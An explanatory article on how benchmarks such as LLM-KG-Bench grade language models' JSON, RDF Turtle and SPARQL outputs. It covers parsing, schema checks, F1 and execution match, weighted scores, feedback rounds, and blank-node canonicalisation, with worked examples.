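# Benchmarks that check the syntax and meaning of structured language-model outputs

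## What does it mean to grade the syntax and the meaning of an output?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare many models on the same test. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions. The model gets a question with, say, four options, and a program checks whether the letter it gives matches the answer key. (Some programs instead check which option the model assigns the highest probability.) The score is the share of questions answered correctly. Such a test is easy to grade, and nobody has to interpret the answers. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of the points.

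Suppose a firm has a language model turn its suppliers' data sheets into database records, which a second program stores without anyone checking them. The second program needs structured output, which is text in a formal notation that a program can read. The program stops with an error if the text breaks the rules of the notation. If the text follows the rules but states something false, the program stores the false record, which is usually worse. An output is syntactically correct if it obeys the grammar of its notation, and semantically correct if it says or does what the task required. Some benchmarks have the model write structured output and then use a program to grade both its syntax and its meaning.

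### The notations

JSON is a notation for records. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs, where a value can be a string, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, a list or another object. A record about an employee might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Paul Lindt",
  "age": 41,
  "city": "Leipzig"
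}
```

The grammar is strict about small things. A comma goes between pairs but not after the last one, a number cannot start with a superfluous zero, and `True` with a capital letter is an error. On the other hand, the grammar is silent about which fields a record needs. That is the job of a schema, and the usual language for writing one is JSON Schema. The schema below follows the pattern of the introductory example in JSON Schema's *Get started*, which also describes a person:

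```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "name": { "type": "string" },
    "age":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "city": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["name", "age"]
}
```

Under this schema, an age of `"41"` is invalid because the quotation marks make it a string. A record without a city is valid, because properties are optional unless the `required` list names them, according to *Required Properties* in the JSON Schema documentation. An age of 14 is also valid. Schema validation checks the fields, types and nesting of the data, and sometimes a range, like the minimum here, but it can't check whether the age given for Paul Lindt is correct.

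RDF is a standard for knowledge graphs, which are sets of facts stored as links between named things. Each fact is a triple of subject, property and object. RDF itself is an abstract model, and people write it down in several notations. JSON-LD dresses a graph up as JSON. Turtle, which W3C, the web's main standards body, standardised in 2014, is more compact:

```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:paul :name "Paul Lindt" .
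:paul :age 41 .
:paul :worksIn :leipzig .
:anna :manages :paul .
```

The first line lets short names such as `:paul` stand for the longer web-style identifiers that RDF uses. Each of the other four lines is one triple and ends with a full stop. Two properties of RDF matter for grading. First, a triple has a direction. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) describes the relationship as running from subject to object, so `:anna :manages :paul` and `:paul :manages :anna` are different facts. Second, a graph is a set of triples, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) lists the ordering of those triples among the things that are "not significant for its meaning".

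To get facts out of a graph one writes a query in SPARQL, which does for RDF what SQL does for tables. This one finds the people Anna manages:

```sparql
PREFIX : <#>
SELECT ?person
WHERE { :anna :manages ?person . }
```

In W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), the SELECT clause identifies the variables that appear in the results, and the WHERE clause gives a pattern to match against the data. The pattern here is a triple with a variable in one position. Only one triple in Paul's graph matches it, so the result is a single row containing `:paul`. The newer versions of both languages, W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) and *RDF 1.2 Turtle* by Beckett, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2026), were still working drafts in June 2026, but examples this simple read the same in either version.

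### Three checks, one after another

Grading an output means checking whether the text parses, then whether it fits the schema, and then whether its content is correct. The order matters because each check applies only to outputs that passed the one before.

A parser is a program that reads text by the rules of a grammar and either builds a data structure or reports an error. This step is mostly objective, but the result can depend on the parser. Bray's JSON standard requires a parser to accept everything the grammar allows and permits it to accept other forms as well, so a lenient parser may pass a text that a strict one rejects. Parsers can also treat the same grammatical text differently. In the record `{"age": 41, "age": 14}`, the name `age` appears twice, which the standard discourages but the grammar allows. Many parsers keep only the last value, 14, while some report an error and some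 return both values.

The schema check is the one benchmarks most often skip or combine with another. It suits JSON because a schema usually already exists. Graph benchmarks can do something similar by checking that an answer uses only the properties the prompt prescribed, each with the right kind of value.

How a grader checks meaning depends on the task. When a model fills in a JSON record, the grader can compare the field values with those of a gold answer, the output that the benchmark treats as correct. When a model writes an RDF graph, the grader compares triples. Queries need a different method because two queries can be written very differently and still retrieve the same data. The grader runs the model's query and the gold query on the same data and compares the results, a method known as execution match.

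The standard can also be much looser than any of these. LLM-KG-Bench, a framework for testing language models on knowledge graphs, includes a task in which the model invents a small social network with a requested number of people. *Developing a Scalable Benchmark for Assessing Large Language Models* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2023) defines one of the task's main scores as the difference between the number of people in the graph and the number requested. The score does not depend on who knows whom. This is a legitimate thing to measure, but "semantically correct" means much less here than it does when every triple has to match.

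Other tasks start from a source text, and the output should agree with it. A program cannot easily test that agreement directly, so it compares the output with a gold answer that someone wrote from the text beforehand. The verdict therefore depends on how well that person read the text.

Because a graph can be partly right, graders usually want a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The usual choice is F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of what the model gave that is right, and recall is the share of what the grader wanted that the model gave. Suppose the gold graph has four triples and the model returns two, both correct. Its precision is 2/2 = 1 and its recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

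F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

An ordinary average would give 0.75. The gap between the ordinary average and F1 widens when one of the shares is very low. A model that returns a hundred triples, including all four correct ones, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.04. The ordinary average of those is 0.52, which is far too generous, while F1 is about 0.08. The same arithmetic works for the rows of a query result.

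### One fact sheet, four answers

For example, a short fact sheet might read, "Paul Lindt, 41, works in Leipzig. His manager is Anna Weber." The model must write these facts in Turtle, using the identifiers and properties given in the prompt. The gold answer is the graph of four triples shown earlier.

In 2023, Meyer and colleagues ran a bigger version of this, using the specifications of a 3D printer from a PDF and a reference graph they curated by hand. Their prompt was also very specific about properties and identifiers. It has to be, because if the model wrote `:supervises` where the gold graph has `:manages`, a simple comparison of triples would mark a true statement wrong.

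Suppose one model answers:

```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:paul :name "Paul Lindt" .
:paul :age 41 .
:paul :worksIn :leipzig
:anna :manages :paul .
```

The full stop after `:leipzig` is missing, so the parser continues to `:anna`, which the grammar doesn't allow there, and reports an error. This leaves no graph for the later checks, so the answer scores 0, even though a human reader would find all four facts in it.

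Another answer is tidier:

```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:paul :name "Paul Lindt" .
:paul :age 41 .
:paul :worksIn :leipzig .
:paul :manages :anna .
```

The answer parses and fits any reasonable schema, since `:manages` can link two people in either direction. Only comparing the triples reveals that the answer wrongly makes Paul Anna's boss. Three of the answer's four triples are correct, and three of the four expected triples are present, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. A stricter grader that requires an identical graph would fail the answer. Whether 0.75 is fair is debatable, because F1 weights every triple equally, but in a program that assigns permissions by rank, an error in this triple would matter far more than an error in Paul's age.

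The next answer looks the least like the gold graph:

```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:anna :manages :paul .
:paul :worksIn :leipzig ;
      :age 41 ;
      :name "Paul Lindt" .
```

The semicolons are Turtle shorthand for repeating the subject. When the parser expands them, it gets exactly the four gold triples. Their order does not count, so the answer passes every check with an F1 of 1.

Finally, a model may give the right graph with some conversation around it:

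```text
Sure! Here is the graph you asked for:

@prefix : <#> .
:paul :name "Paul Lindt" .
:paul :age 41 .
:paul :worksIn :leipzig .
:anna :manages :paul .

Let me know if you need anything else.
```

Suppose a model's reply starts with "Sure!" and then gives correct Turtle. If the grader passes the whole reply to the parser, the parser fails at "Sure!" and the score is 0. If the grader extracts the Turtle first, the same reply scores 1. Both policies are defensible, since the first tests whether another program can use the raw output directly and the second tests whether the model got the facts right, but the prompt should make clear which one applies. Under LLM-KG-Bench's syntax-repair prompt, the model must reply with a single fenced code block and no other text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Related Tasks* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this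 rule with an invented dialogue in which the model receives broken Turtle and replies that a dot is missing. The diagnosis is correct, but the reply contains no Turtle, so the program asks again.

In the 2023 test with the 3D printer, the parsing check visibly affected the scores. Meyer and colleagues gave each model the task twenty times. GPT-4 had a higher average F1 than GPT-3.5 because of one very good response, but it often wrote Turtle that would not parse. GPT-3.5's output always parsed, and its median F1 was slightly higher. These are models from mid-2023, so the ranking is only of historical interest. But whenever an unparseable answer scores 0, a single F1 figure combines how well a model knows the facts with how reliably it writes valid syntax.

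### When the grader is wrong

A grader can accept a wrong output (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail).

False passes come easily with queries. Suppose the question is whom Anna manages, and the model writes this:

```sparql
PREFIX : <#>
SELECT ?person
WHERE { ?person :worksIn :leipzig . }
```

This query finds everyone who works in Leipzig. If Paul is the only person in the graph who does, it returns `:paul`, the same result as the gold query, and passes execution match. If the graph also included a colleague in Leipzig who reports to someone else, the two results would differ. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their own SPARQL scores compare only result sets, and that a matching result does not always mean the query has the intended meaning.

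The earlier JSON record can also produce a false fail. If the gold answer has `"city": "Leipzig"` and the model writes `"Leipzig, Germany"`, an exact comparison of values marks the field wrong, though few people would. Comparing the reordered Turtle answer with the gold text character by character would cause the same kind of mistake on a larger scale.

The two errors can cancel out in the score. If 60 of 100 outputs are right, and the grader rejects 10 of those and accepts 10 of the wrong ones, it still reports the correct score of 60% despite giving 20 wrong verdicts.

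### Why the makers of LLM-KG-Bench left multiple choice

BIG-bench, a large community collection of automated tests for language models, would have been the natural starting point. *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation* (2023), an early study with LLM-KG-Bench, calls BIG-bench's structure robust, and LLM-KG-Bench stayed compatible with it. But Meyer and colleagues complained in 2023 that BIG-bench and similar projects had no scoring specific to knowledge graphs and did not relate scores to problem size. In 2025, Meyer and colleagues wrote that BIG-bench fell short for this kind of work partly because its programming interface was inadequate, and partly because it focused on multiple-choice tasks and on scores based on text similarity. Multiple-choice tasks don't require the model to write a graph. Text similarity can be used to score a written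 graph, but it can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Swapping the two names in the last line of Paul's graph puts the wrong person in charge but changes at most eight characters, while the reordered answer, in which every fact is right, differs from the gold text by far more than that.

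## How is such a benchmark built and run?

LLM-KG-Bench began in 2023 with three tasks, which Meyer and colleagues tried on three models. In 2024, Meyer, Frey and colleagues added tasks on SPARQL queries and had the program send models their errors for correction (*Assessing SPARQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*). Version 3 came out in 2025. *LLM-KG-Bench 3.0* (Meyer, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, and the journal *Semantic Web* published a longer account by Meyer and colleagues, with more models, in July 2026.

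### From the prompt to the stored log

The basic unit is the task class, a piece of code that generates a prompt and grades the answer. One class covers the repair of broken RDF. It has a parameter for the notation, which gives three tasks, one each for Turtle, JSON-LD and N-Triples (a simpler form of Turtle with one complete triple per line). Each task has five entries, and each entry pairs a damaged document with the intact version. Meyer and colleagues damaged the documents by removing or adding a formatting character, misspelling a prefix, escaping a character wrongly inside a string, or combining a language and a data type in a way RDF doesn't allow.

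Suppose an entry is Paul Lindt's graph without the full stop after `:leipzig`. The prompt contains this document and the parser's error message, which gives a line number and the characters the grammar would have allowed there. Its instructions are to fix all syntax errors, change as few characters as possible, and answer in a fenced code block (text between two lines of three backticks). A second piece of code, the connector, sends the prompt to the model and returns the reply. All connectors offer the same function, so the same task can run on a commercial model through a company's interface and on an open model that the researchers host themselves.

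The program then looks for the code block and passes its contents to the parser. If the contents parse, the program compares their triples with those of the intact document. If the block is missing or the document still has errors, the program sends the model a description of the problem, and the model tries again, for up to three rounds. The program records scores for the first and best answers, and the gap between them shows how much the model gained from the feedback.

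Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the program repeats every task many times. In the 2024 tests, each model did each task 50 times, ten times for each of the five entries. Meyer and colleagues kept the number of entries small so that they could run more repetitions. The average of 50 answers is a fairly stable estimate of how a model does on those five entries, but a much less reliable guide to how it would do on a sixth.

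The benchmark logs all prompts, answers and scores, so Meyer and colleagues can correct the grading code and rerun it on the stored answers without paying for new ones. Regrading works best for first answers, because a second answer responds to the feedback on the first. If the corrected grader would have accepted the first answer or sent different feedback, the rest of the dialogue would not have happened as recorded.

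### What the feedback gives away

If the model writes a SPARQL query that doesn't parse, the program sends back the error message from rdflib, the Python library that does the parsing. If the query parses but returns nothing, the program sends a message that begins "Maybe you want to think again about your answer." The dialogue ends as soon as a query returns any result, even a wrong one, such as a list of everyone in Leipzig instead of the people Anna manages. This design is reasonable because a real application could detect both kinds of failure without knowing the right answer.

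The second message, about empty results, can help a great deal. Meyer and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about the public knowledge graph Wikidata. The models had an F1 of 0.699 with their first answers and 0.972 after feedback. Since 99% of their first queries already parsed, nearly all of this gain must have come from the message about empty results. The message is a strong hint if the right answer is never empty. In practice an empty result is sometimes correct, and then the message would lead the model to replace a good query with a bad one. Meyer and colleagues say the evaluation needs more work on queries without results.

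Feedback on syntax mattered more with CoyPu-Mini, a graph small enough to fit entirely in the prompt. When the prompt gave the graph in JSON-LD, 316 of the models' 450 first answers contained a valid query, and 391 did after feedback. With Turtle, the number rose from 401 to 434.

### Forgiving parsers

Version 3 is strict about the code block because models often didn't follow the output format in 2023. The prompts in *Benchmarking the Abilities of Large Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Creation* asked for Turtle and no other text, but the models often added a short explanation or put backticks around the Turtle, and a Turtle parser rejects both. So that these answers could still be evaluated in the task of repairing Turtle, the grader deleted the line responsible for each parser error and parsed the rest again, until the document was valid or empty.

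This procedure would remove the "Sure!" and the closing pleasantry from a chatty reply and give the four correct triples an F1 of 1. For the answer with the missing full stop, it would keep two or three of the four triples, depending on which line the parser reports, so the F1 would be 0.67 or 0.86 instead of 0.

The researchers acknowledged that their procedure could reward answers that are useless in practice unless they get special post-processing. They also found that the newer versions of GPT and Claude broke the format rules more often than the older ones. Claude 2.0, for example, seemed to fix the errors in a broken file but, unlike Claude 1.3, did not return plain Turtle. Someone who looked only at the forgiving score could have missed that the newer model was harder to connect to other software.

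They proposed combining stricter tests with feedback, and version 3 does this. It also accommodates how the models format their answers, since the prompt now requires the backticks that used to count as a mistake. A separate brevity score records whether the model wrote anything outside the block.

Some benchmarks still use lenient parsers, sometimes for good reasons. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026), the grader extracted the first SELECT block from each reply and put brackets around bare names such as `tributaryOf`, which SPARQL would otherwise reject. After these changes, the parser accepted 87.4% of the queries from a model with 8 billion parameters and 93.4% of those from one with 70 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The researchers had deliberately given the models no list of valid names,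 so the changes were fair for their purpose, and they state that the figures cover only the structure of the query. The share of replies that a database would have accepted unchanged must have been lower.

### The main tasks

| Task | What the model gets | What it must write | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDF repair | a graph with syntax errors and the parser's message | the corrected graph | triples and text |
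| SPARQL repair | a query with one syntax error and the parser's message | the corrected query | query results |
| Text to SPARQL | a question and information about a graph | a query | query results |
| SPARQL to answer | a small graph and a query | the query's result, one value per line | values |
| Link counting | a generated graph of people who know each other | the person whom most others know | that person's identifier |
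| Fact extraction | the text of a fact sheet | a Turtle graph | triples |

Repairing queries is the easiest of the SPARQL tasks. In 2024 the models fixed about 80% of the errors on the first try. They most often missed hyphens in variable names, such as `?foo-bar`, which SPARQL doesn't allow.

Text-to-SPARQL results depend heavily on what the model knows about the graph. Some variants supply the whole graph, others only its schema (the kinds of things and properties it contains), the relevant part of the graph, or a list of identifiers. The smallest graph describes an organisation in 29 triples. Meyer and colleagues made a second copy of it with numbers in place of the readable identifiers, and the prompt for this copy includes a translation table. A model can guess what `:worksIn` means, but it has to use the table to interpret a number. Most of the models in the 2024 tests had little trouble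 with the readable version, but only Gemini 1.5 came close to a perfect score on the numeric one.

In the SPARQL-to-answer task, the model reads a graph and works out the result of a query. The grader computes F1 under four increasingly tolerant comparisons and averages the values. The first comparison is exact, the second ignores spaces at the ends of a line, the third also ignores quotation marks and similar slips, and the fourth also ignores capitalization and some prefixes. If every value in an otherwise correct answer has a space after it, only the exact comparison fails and the answer scores 0.75. If every value is in quotation marks, the answer scores 0.5. In 2024, about 75% of the answers were perfect and about 90% were right under the most tolerant comparison, so more than half of the imperfect answers had only formatting problems.

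A generator creates the link-counting graphs at any size the researchers want. In the 2023 version, each person is known by two people, except for one who is known by three or four. The smallest graph, with six people, was unexpectedly hard for the commercial models, probably because the correct person had only one more incoming link than the others. GPT-3.5 consistently reversed the direction of the links and named the person who knew the most others.

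A reviewer of the article by Meyer and colleagues objected that database software already does counting and query evaluation more reliably than a language model, and that the benchmark never has a model work with a real graph database. The benchmark might therefore overestimate how useful the models are in practice. In the published version, Meyer and colleagues concede both points and defend these tasks as measurements of basic abilities. That seems fair as long as nobody uses the scores to predict performance on a real project. *Characterizing Knowledge Graph Tasks in LLM Benchmarks Using Cognitive Complexity Frameworks* (2025) classifies the tasks by the knowledge and operations they require and finds some kinds of demand under-represented. In the classification that Meyer and colleagues print, no task is rated above "medium" for the number of relations a solver must consider at once.

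### What the weights reward

For the two query-writing tasks, the benchmark combines syntax and meaning into one score:

score = 0.2 × parses + 0.8 × F1 of the result

"Parses" is 1 if the parser accepts the query and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct answer is a list of four people, and the model's query returns three people, two of them correct. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57. The query parses, so the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.57 ≈ 0.66.

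A query that parses but returns only wrong people scores 0.2, so very different models can get the same average. A model that always writes valid queries but never returns a right result averages 0.2, and so does one that answers one question in five perfectly and writes unparseable text for the other four. Most users would prefer the second model, because they can at least see when it fails.

The formula for repairing RDF has three parts:

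score = 0.1 × text similarity + 0.2 × parses + 0.7 × F1 of the triples

The text similarity measures how close the model's document is to the expected one as a string of characters, so it rewards a model for leaving the formatting alone. The program computes the F1 only if the document parses. An otherwise perfect repair that leaves one syntax error can therefore score at most 0.1.

There is an easy way to avoid this, which is to delete the broken statement. Suppose the intact document has ten triples, and the model removes the damaged one and returns the other nine. The result parses. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.9, so F1 is 0.947. With a text similarity of 0.95 the score is

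0.1 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.947 ≈ 0.96

A real repair scores 1. Losing a fact lowers the score by 0.04, and by even less in a larger graph, although a silent loss can do more harm than a file that fails to load. The weights are a convention, and any other choice would also produce some odd scores. It helps that the benchmark also stores the component scores separately. *T2S-Metrics* (2026), which presents a software library for grading generated SPARQL, argues for reporting several measures together because they diagnose errors better than any single one.

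### The run with 41 models

For the journal article, Meyer and colleagues ran 26 tasks on 41 models. Three tasks were repairing RDF, four were finding the shortest path between two nodes of a graph, eight were counting links, and eleven involved queries or questions. They did not include fact extraction. To balance cost and confidence, they ran each task 20 times on each of the ten proprietary models and 50 times on each of the 31 open ones, which makes 10 × 26 × 20 + 31 × 26 × 50 = 45,500 dialogues.

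The article's ranking covers only the SPARQL tasks. It combines five measures: whether the model's first and best queries parse, how well it works out results, and how well its first and best queries score under the weighted formula. Claude 3.5 Haiku came first with 0.94, and Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, came last with 0.01. About a quarter of the models were close to perfect, and the tasks had become too easy to tell them apart.

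Syntax was easier than meaning for most models. Some small ones, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, wrote or repaired syntax well but had serious problems with everything else. The combined score favors such models because it counts parsing twice, once on its own and once inside the weighted formula. A model whose queries always parsed but whose results were always wrong would get (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.48 in a plain average of the five measures.

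Two models trained for programming, DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder, were unusual in being very good at writing SPARQL queries but poor at working out what a given query returns. People who write SPARQL fluently can normally also read it. Llama-3-8B often improved its first answer after feedback, and it gained more than most other models.

The researchers also used t-tests, with the usual threshold of 0.05, to check which of the models below Claude 3.5 Haiku differed significantly from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not, so they form a leading group with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro is in this group with a score of 0.90, although o1-preview and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.91 and are outside it. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of repetitions for proprietary models and the larger variation in Gemini's scores, so a model can join the leading group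 because the evidence about it is weaker. Gemini 1.5 Flash missed the group with a p-value of 0.039, which is weak evidence of a difference when so many comparisons are made. The tests also probably make the differences look more certain than they are, because the repeated answers come from only five questions per dataset and are not fully independent.

The article also compared the models' performance when they received the graphs in Turtle and in JSON-LD. In its table, eight models did significantly better overall with Turtle, eight did better with JSON-LD, and 25 showed no significant difference. (The accompanying text gives seven for Turtle, which leaves the total one short.) The Llama models tended to do better with JSON-LD and the Qwen models with Turtle, perhaps because of their training data, which is not public. The models with no significant difference include Gemini 1.5 Pro, which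 handled both notations well, and Qwen2-0.5B, which failed with both.

### Does a larger model help?

Heim, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *How do Scaling Laws Apply to Knowledge Graph Engineering Tasks?*, used results from version 3 to study the effect of model size. They took 26 open models and sorted them into four groups. For each of 23 task variants they first tested whether the groups differed at all, with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks and doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. The groups differed significantly in every variant. They then compared the groups in pairs with Dunn tests and corrected for the number of comparisons. The mean scores for some of the tasks, with sizes in billions of parameters, were:

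| Task | Up to 3 | Over 3 to 8 | Over 8 to 33 | Over 33 to 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL to answer, graph in Turtle | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Text to SPARQL, with the relevant part of the graph | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Text to SPARQL, with the full schema | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Link counting, graph in Turtle | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Larger models usually did better, but in about half of the variants the two groups of largest models did not differ significantly. Sometimes both groups scored near the maximum, so the smaller models were better value, and sometimes both scored poorly. Within a family, a larger model occasionally did worse than the next smaller one, so Heim and colleagues advise testing neighbouring sizes too.

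These results also separate syntax from meaning more clearly than the combined ranking does. When the models got the full schema, 72% of their final queries parsed, but the mean F1 of the results was only 0.13. When they got the relevant part of the graph, 81% parsed and the mean F1 was 0.57. Meyer and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2024 with other models on Beastiary, a graph of about 98,000 triples. The best F1 in each dialogue averaged 0.19 with the schema, 0.61 with the relevant part of the graph, and 0.76 with a plain list of the identifiers needed. Much of the models' apparent difficulty in writing queries is therefore difficulty in finding the right names and connections.

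The best proprietary model averaged only 0.49 on the three text-to-SPARQL variants that Heim and colleagues analysed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the proprietary models tested, scores 0.94 in the journal article's ranking, which covers a different mix of tasks and includes points for syntax. A reader who saw only the 0.94 would expect far better queries than Haiku wrote for these variants.

### Newer results

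The large run included only models released by April 2025, so its ranking is not a useful guide for choosing a model in late 2026. Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the gap between syntax and meaning persists in newer models, though they use different tasks and their scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

The closest parallel is *NL2SHACL-Bench*, published in August 2026. Models translate plain-language rules into SHACL, a language for stating conditions that an RDF graph must satisfy. Current models were very good at writing valid SHACL, but they often got the condition wrong. In one typical error, the rule required following two links in a row and the model wrote only the first. The output is still valid SHACL, but a program that uses it will check the wrong thing.

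*Agentic SPARQL* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B as agents that could query real databases, look at the results and try again. The reviewer found this kind of interaction missing from LLM-KG-Bench. Of the 38,886 queries the two models sent, 75.7% ran successfully. Some failed queries are acceptable when an agent is exploring. GPT-5.2 sent nine queries per question on average and answered between 42% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on how much it learned about the databases beforehand. This low accuracy reflects more than query writing, because the agent also had to find out which databases held the data.

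Systems built for the purpose do better. At the first TEXT2SPARQL challenge, in 2025, the best entrants scored only about 0.5, according to Meyer and colleagues. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached an F1 of 0.72 on English questions about DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and 0.78 on Spanish ones. The winning system collects information about the database's structure and puts the useful parts into the prompt. It beat the second-placed system by 17% in English and 59% in Spanish, so its scores are a poor guide to what a typical system can do.

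The design of the graph also affects scores. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) tested eight models with eight versions of an ontology, the formal description of the classes and properties in a graph. Over more than 16,000 runs, the design of the ontology was one of the dominant factors in whether the models wrote correct queries. The same model can therefore do well or badly at text to SPARQL depending on the graph and prompt, so a score applies only to the combination tested.

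## How does a program decide whether a differently written answer is right?

A model's answer can differ from the gold answer in layout, order, labels or wording and still be correct. The grading program needs a rule that separates harmless differences from real errors. The standard that defines a notation settles some cases. In RDF, for example, the order of triples in a graph doesn't matter. The makers of the benchmark have to decide the rest, and the same answer can score 0 under one reasonable rule and 1 under another.

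### Comparing RDF graphs

Once the grader has parsed both RDF texts, it checks which triples they share. Identifiers match if their full forms are the same, character for character. Numbers with the same value may not match. W3C gives the example of the integers written "1" and "01", which are different terms in RDF. In Turtle, `:age 41` and `:age "41"` also differ, just as 41 and "41" do in JSON. If a leading zero shouldn't matter, the grader has to convert numbers to their values before it compares them.

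A bigger difficulty is that RDF allows nodes without names. A fact sheet may put Paul's office on floor 3 and Anna's on floor 5 without giving either office an identifier. Turtle writes such a blank node with an underscore and a temporary label. This might be the gold graph:

```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:paul :worksAt _:a .
_:a :floor 3 .
:anna :worksAt _:b .
_:b :floor 5 .
```

And this might be the model's answer:

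```turtle
@prefix : <#> .
:paul :worksAt _:b .
_:b :floor 3 .
:anna :worksAt _:a .
_:a :floor 5 .
```

The two graphs share no triples as written, so a naive comparison gives an F1 of 0. But the answer is right, because a label like `_:a` has meaning only within its own file, and the model has just swapped the two labels.

W3C calls two such graphs isomorphic, meaning that some pairing of their blank nodes makes the triples identical. Here the grader would have to pair `_:a` with `_:b` and `_:b` with `_:a`. With two blank nodes in each graph, there are only two possible pairings, but with ten there are 3,628,800, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

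A W3C standard offers a better way, canonicalisation, which relabels the blank nodes of each graph according to the graph's content alone. Longley (2024), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization*, describes the algorithm, which works roughly as follows:

1. For each blank node, collect the triples that mention it. Write `a` for the node itself and `z` for any other blank node, sort the lines, and compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text.
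2. If no other node has the same hash, give the node a new label. The labels are `c14n0`, `c14n1` and so on, in the order of the hashes.
3. If several nodes share a hash, follow their links to other blank nodes, and further if necessary, until the surroundings tell them apart. Nodes that still look alike are interchangeable, and it doesn't matter which gets which label.

In the example, Paul's office produces the same two lines in both files, one for Paul working there and one for floor 3, so it gets the same hash and the same new label in both. Anna's office also gets matching labels in the two files, so the two graphs are identical after relabelling. The standard guarantees that two graphs have the same canonical form if and only if they are isomorphic.

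*RDF.Canonicalization*, a module of an RDF library for the programming language Elixir, tests for isomorphism in this way. Its documentation includes a graph in which one unnamed node links to a second, which links to the number 42. If both nodes are relabelled, the test returns true. If the link to 42 starts from a third node instead of the second, the test returns false.

The third step can take extremely long on a highly symmetrical graph, where many nodes can't be told apart by their connections. Longley considers such graphs very rare in real data but requires software to guard against them by stopping early. A benchmark needs the same precaution, since a model could write such a graph by accident.

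Canonicalisation is less useful for partial credit. Suppose the model puts Paul's office on floor 4. Only one of the four triples is wrong, so F1 should be 0.75. But the mistake changes the hash of Paul's office, which may now sort after the hash of Anna's. If it does, the two offices swap labels, none of the four triples matches, and F1 falls to 0. Longley warns that comparing canonical forms can suggest more changes than there are. A fairer grader looks for the pairing of nodes that makes the most triples match. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) describes this method in Smatch, a measure for graphs that represent the meaning of sentences. Smatch searches by trial and improvement, so it can miss the best pairing, but a later version, Smatch++, uses an exact search to find it.

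Two graphs can also have the same meaning without being isomorphic. If a graph contains `:anna :manages :paul`, the extra triple `:anna :manages _:x` adds nothing, because it states only that Anna manages somebody. An isomorphism test still rejects the longer graph. *Canonical Forms for Isomorphic and Equivalent RDF* presents a second canonical form, computed after removing such redundant triples. Both of its algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but results for 9.9 million real graphs suggest that hard cases are rare.

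### Comparing query results

A grader could compare two queries part by part without running them. A common measure for Spider, a collection of questions about SQL databases, did this but ignored the values in the queries' conditions. *SPARQLing Database Queries from Intermediate Question Decompositions* (2021) points out that even incomplete queries, which no database could run, sometimes scored high on it. Execution match avoids this problem. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* (2025) defines it, under the name execution accuracy, as

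EA = (1/N) × Σ 1[qᵢ compiles and ans(qᵢ) = ans(gᵢ)]

Here N is the number of questions, qᵢ is the model's query for question i, gᵢ is the gold query, and ans is the result of running a query. The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If a model answers ten questions and eight of its queries compile but only five return the gold result, EA is 0.5.

The formula doesn't specify when two results are equal, including whether their rows must be in the same order. For the question of whom Anna manages, order doesn't matter, so the grader should compare the rows as a set. If the question asks for her staff from oldest to youngest, a set comparison would also accept them from youngest to oldest. Comparing ordered lists fixes this but can reject a correct answer when there are ties, because SPARQL may return two people of the same age in either order. Ties also matter when a query sorts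 its rows and keeps only the first. For SQL queries of this kind, the 2021 work only checks that the one row appears in the other result.

The score also depends on whether duplicates count. Suppose the gold query returns the ages 41, 41 and 29, and the model's query removes duplicates and returns 41 and 29. The results are identical as sets, but as bags, which keep duplicates, the model has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* uses bags for its F1. That makes sense if someone will calculate with the result, since the average age is 37 with the duplicate and 35 without it. For a list of names, the duplicate usually makes no difference.

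Empty results cause problems for both execution match and F1. If the reference result is empty, a query with a misspelled property also returns nothing and passes execution match. F1 is undefined when both results are empty, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Walter and Bast (2025) exclude all questions with an empty reference result when evaluating *GRASP*, a system in which a language model explores a knowledge graph before writing its query.

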